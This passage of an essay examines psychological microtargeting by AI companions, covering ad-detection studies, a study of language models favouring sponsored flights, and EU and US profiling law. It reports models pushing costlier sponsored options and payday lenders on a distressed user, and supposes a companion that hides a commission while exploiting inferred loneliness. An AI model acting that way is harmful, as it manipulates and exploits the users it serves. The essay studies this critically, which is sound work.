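People can learn to recognise ads written for their own personality. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed 284 British women ten ads from the 2017 beauty campaign and asked which ones targeted them. Women who had just taken an extraversion test and seen their result were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had taken an unrelated test.

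In a second experiment, with 544 people, taking the extraversion test without seeing the result raised accuracy from 67% to 83%. Reading a description of extraversion made almost no difference. People evidently had to think about their own personality as well as the advertiser's method.

These results overstate how well the training would work in practice, because it covered the one trait that the advertiser was using. A real user wouldn't know whether an ad was targeting their extraversion, their neuroticism or a passing mood. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also measured only whether people recognised the targeted ads. The women might have found "Beauty doesn't have to shout" just as appealing after working out that it was aimed at introverts.

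Software could instead detect when a text suits its reader's personality, and *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* describes an attempt to build a model that does this. The researchers trained a model on the comments and personality tests of 1,105 Reddit users. They used it to estimate the personalities of about 10,000 others, then trained a second model to predict those estimates from a story each person had read and liked.

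The second model's predictions correlated at 0.13 with the estimated traits, but *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports an average correlation of 0.05 with real questionnaire scores. At that level, the model would put about 52% of people on the correct side of the median, so a warning system that relied on it would do little better than chance. People choose stories for many reasons besides personality, so text deliberately tailored to personality might be easier to detect.

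### Asking for a comparison

A user can also change the request. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, told twelve language models to act as assistants for a travel site with sponsored airlines. A simulated user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight when the user added different text to the request.

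| Addition to the request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates the table's effect. The request that worked best also told the model to choose by price, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight has already decided what matters, but it's harder to write such a rule for a companion's recommendation of a book, a course or a dating service, where the best choice is a matter of taste.

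The study tested no human users, and the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, were old by 2026. The most worrying result came when a user described financial distress and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders. The OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96%. Maier and colleagues did not test whether their requests would prevent this. A person in financial distress may not know to ask for alternatives, and neither may a lonely person whose AI companion has just made a friendly suggestion.

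### European law

Europe has the broadest legal limits on profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as health, interests or behaviour, which would include estimating loneliness from chats. A company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent, and must tell people why it uses their data. Article 21 lets anyone stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, which an ad rarely has.

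Article 9 of the GDPR protects sensitive data, including health, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent to use such data for advertising. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, so the rule also applies when a company infers a diagnosis instead of asking for one.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million under this law in 2025, partly because it lacked a proper legal basis for using people's emotional data, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The case did not establish that Replika had used those data to choose ads.

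The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 26 bans online platforms from showing ads selected by profiling that uses sensitive data. Article 28 bans them from showing any ads selected by profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. But the law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and distributes it to the public. That definition covers Instagram but may not cover a chatbot that talks with each user privately.

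EU Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data directly from the person and the person explicitly consented to that use. The regulation bans profiling with sensitive data to target these ads, even with consent. Ads must name their sponsor and, if they are targeted using personal data, explain how the targeting works.

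Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU in autumn 2025. Meta called the requirements unworkable. This removed paid psychological targeting of voters, but also ordinary ads from small parties that had never profiled anyone. Parties can still publish unpaid posts, and the platforms' algorithms still determine who sees them.

The EU's AI Act deals most directly with manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans require a material distortion of someone's behaviour that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so a regulator would not always need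 to prove that it was intended.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices. They could apply to a system that infers loneliness from the sound of someone's voice, but not to one that infers it from typed messages.

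### American law

The American companion laws are mainly about suicide, children and whether users know they are talking to a machine. California's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind known minors every three hours, by default, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The law has no rule on profiling or advertising.

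In September 2026 California's governor signed a further law for minors, which sets time limits on chatbot use and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's law on AI companions, which Rijo dates to 5 November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Its reminders that the companion isn't human must be given to adults as well as minors.

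California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, defines personal information to include inferences used to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends", attitudes or predispositions. Californians can ask larger companies to disclose these inferences, and can stop them from selling the information or sharing it for advertising based on activity across different businesses. These rights do not generally stop a company from using its own users' chats to choose what it recommends to them.

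The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, a power it used in the Cambridge Analytica case. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with information from conversations. Such an order is an inquiry and does not mean the commission has found wrongdoing. Mills also reports that three organisations complained to the commission about Replika in January 2025, alleging deceptive marketing and manipulative sales tactics.

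### One recommendation under each rule

Suppose a 35-year-old man has moved to a new city and talks to an AI companion most nights. The companion infers from his messages that he is lonely and recommends a supper club that costs €40 a month. It doesn't mention that the club pays a commission to the company that runs the companion.

| Rule | Steps it reaches | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
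| GDPR | Collection, inference and delivery | The company needs a legal basis and must stop profiling him for marketing if he objects |
| Digital Services Act | Inference and delivery | Banned if the app is an online platform and the profile uses sensitive data |
| Political advertising regulation | Collection, inference, message and delivery | Not covered, because the club isn't political |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Inference and message | Probably allowed, because significant harm is unlikely |
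| AI Act, Article 50 | Message | Allowed if he knows the companion is an AI |
| California's 2025 companion law | Message | Allowed |
| New York's companion law | Message | Allowed, with reminders that the companion isn't human |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Collection and inference | Allowed, but he can ask to see the inference |
| Federal Trade Commission's powers | Collection and message | Possibly deceptive, because the companion hides the commission |

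Under the two European data rules, much depends on whether loneliness counts as health data, which the law does not clearly settle. The company would say that loneliness is a common feeling, not an illness. A regulator could reply that the company had inferred something about his mental health, especially if its system grouped him with depressed users. The answer could determine whether the company needs his explicit consent.

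The harm threshold in the AI Act makes the rule poorly suited to many small, profitable nudges that each do little harm to any one person. A companion that recommends a €40 supper club might do the user good. If it instead recommended a casino and he lost his savings, the company would have a much weaker defence.

Hiding the commission is the easiest part to challenge. EU consumer law also treats failing to make commercial intent clear as misleading if it is likely to affect a purchase. The company could avoid this problem by adding "The club pays us for this recommendation" and still use his loneliness to decide when to recommend the club.

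### Regulating inferences as well as collection

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a British parliamentary committee proposed protecting inferred data as strongly as collected data. The case for doing so is stronger for AI companions than for Facebook Likes. A companion has to collect intimate details to do what its users want, so a strict limit on collection would ban the product along with the abuse. A limit on what the company may infer, or on how it may use the inferences, would still let users have these conversations.

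Consent to data collection is also weak evidence of what someone would accept later. The man knows he has mentioned eating alone, but he doesn't know that a model may combine this with his late hours and short replies to estimate how readily he will buy something. He can't correct a wrong estimate unless he can see it.

The main practical objection to legal limits on profiling is that violations are hard to prove. A ban on scoring users for loneliness would miss a system that, like Meta's ad delivery, responds to patterns in behaviour without labelling them. Regulators could instead audit recommendations using pairs of test accounts, one posing as lonely and the other as cheerful, and require companies to keep records of paid recommendations. An audit would detect a consistent difference in treatment, but not whether that difference changed anyone's decision.

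The same inference could also be useful, leading a companion to suggest a free walking group or notice that someone is in danger. California's companion law requires operators to respond to suicidal users, which they can't do without inferring something about people's state of mind. A general ban on psychological inference would conflict with that duty. Carrella and colleagues note that people tend to like personalised services more than the data collection behind them, so many users might also resent losing those services.

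In the United States, the hardest objection to limits on profiling is free expression. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing drugs, treating the use of the data as part of the marketers' speech. A ban on using a person's inferred loneliness to write a recommendation could face the same challenge, and a ban that covered political messages would be even harder to defend.

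A narrower rule could allow the inference for care and ordinary conversation but forbid its use in paid recommendations. This would still restrict some commercial speech but would not affect the walking group or the suicide check. A duty to disclose the payment would restrict even less speech, though a label alone might not protect many people.
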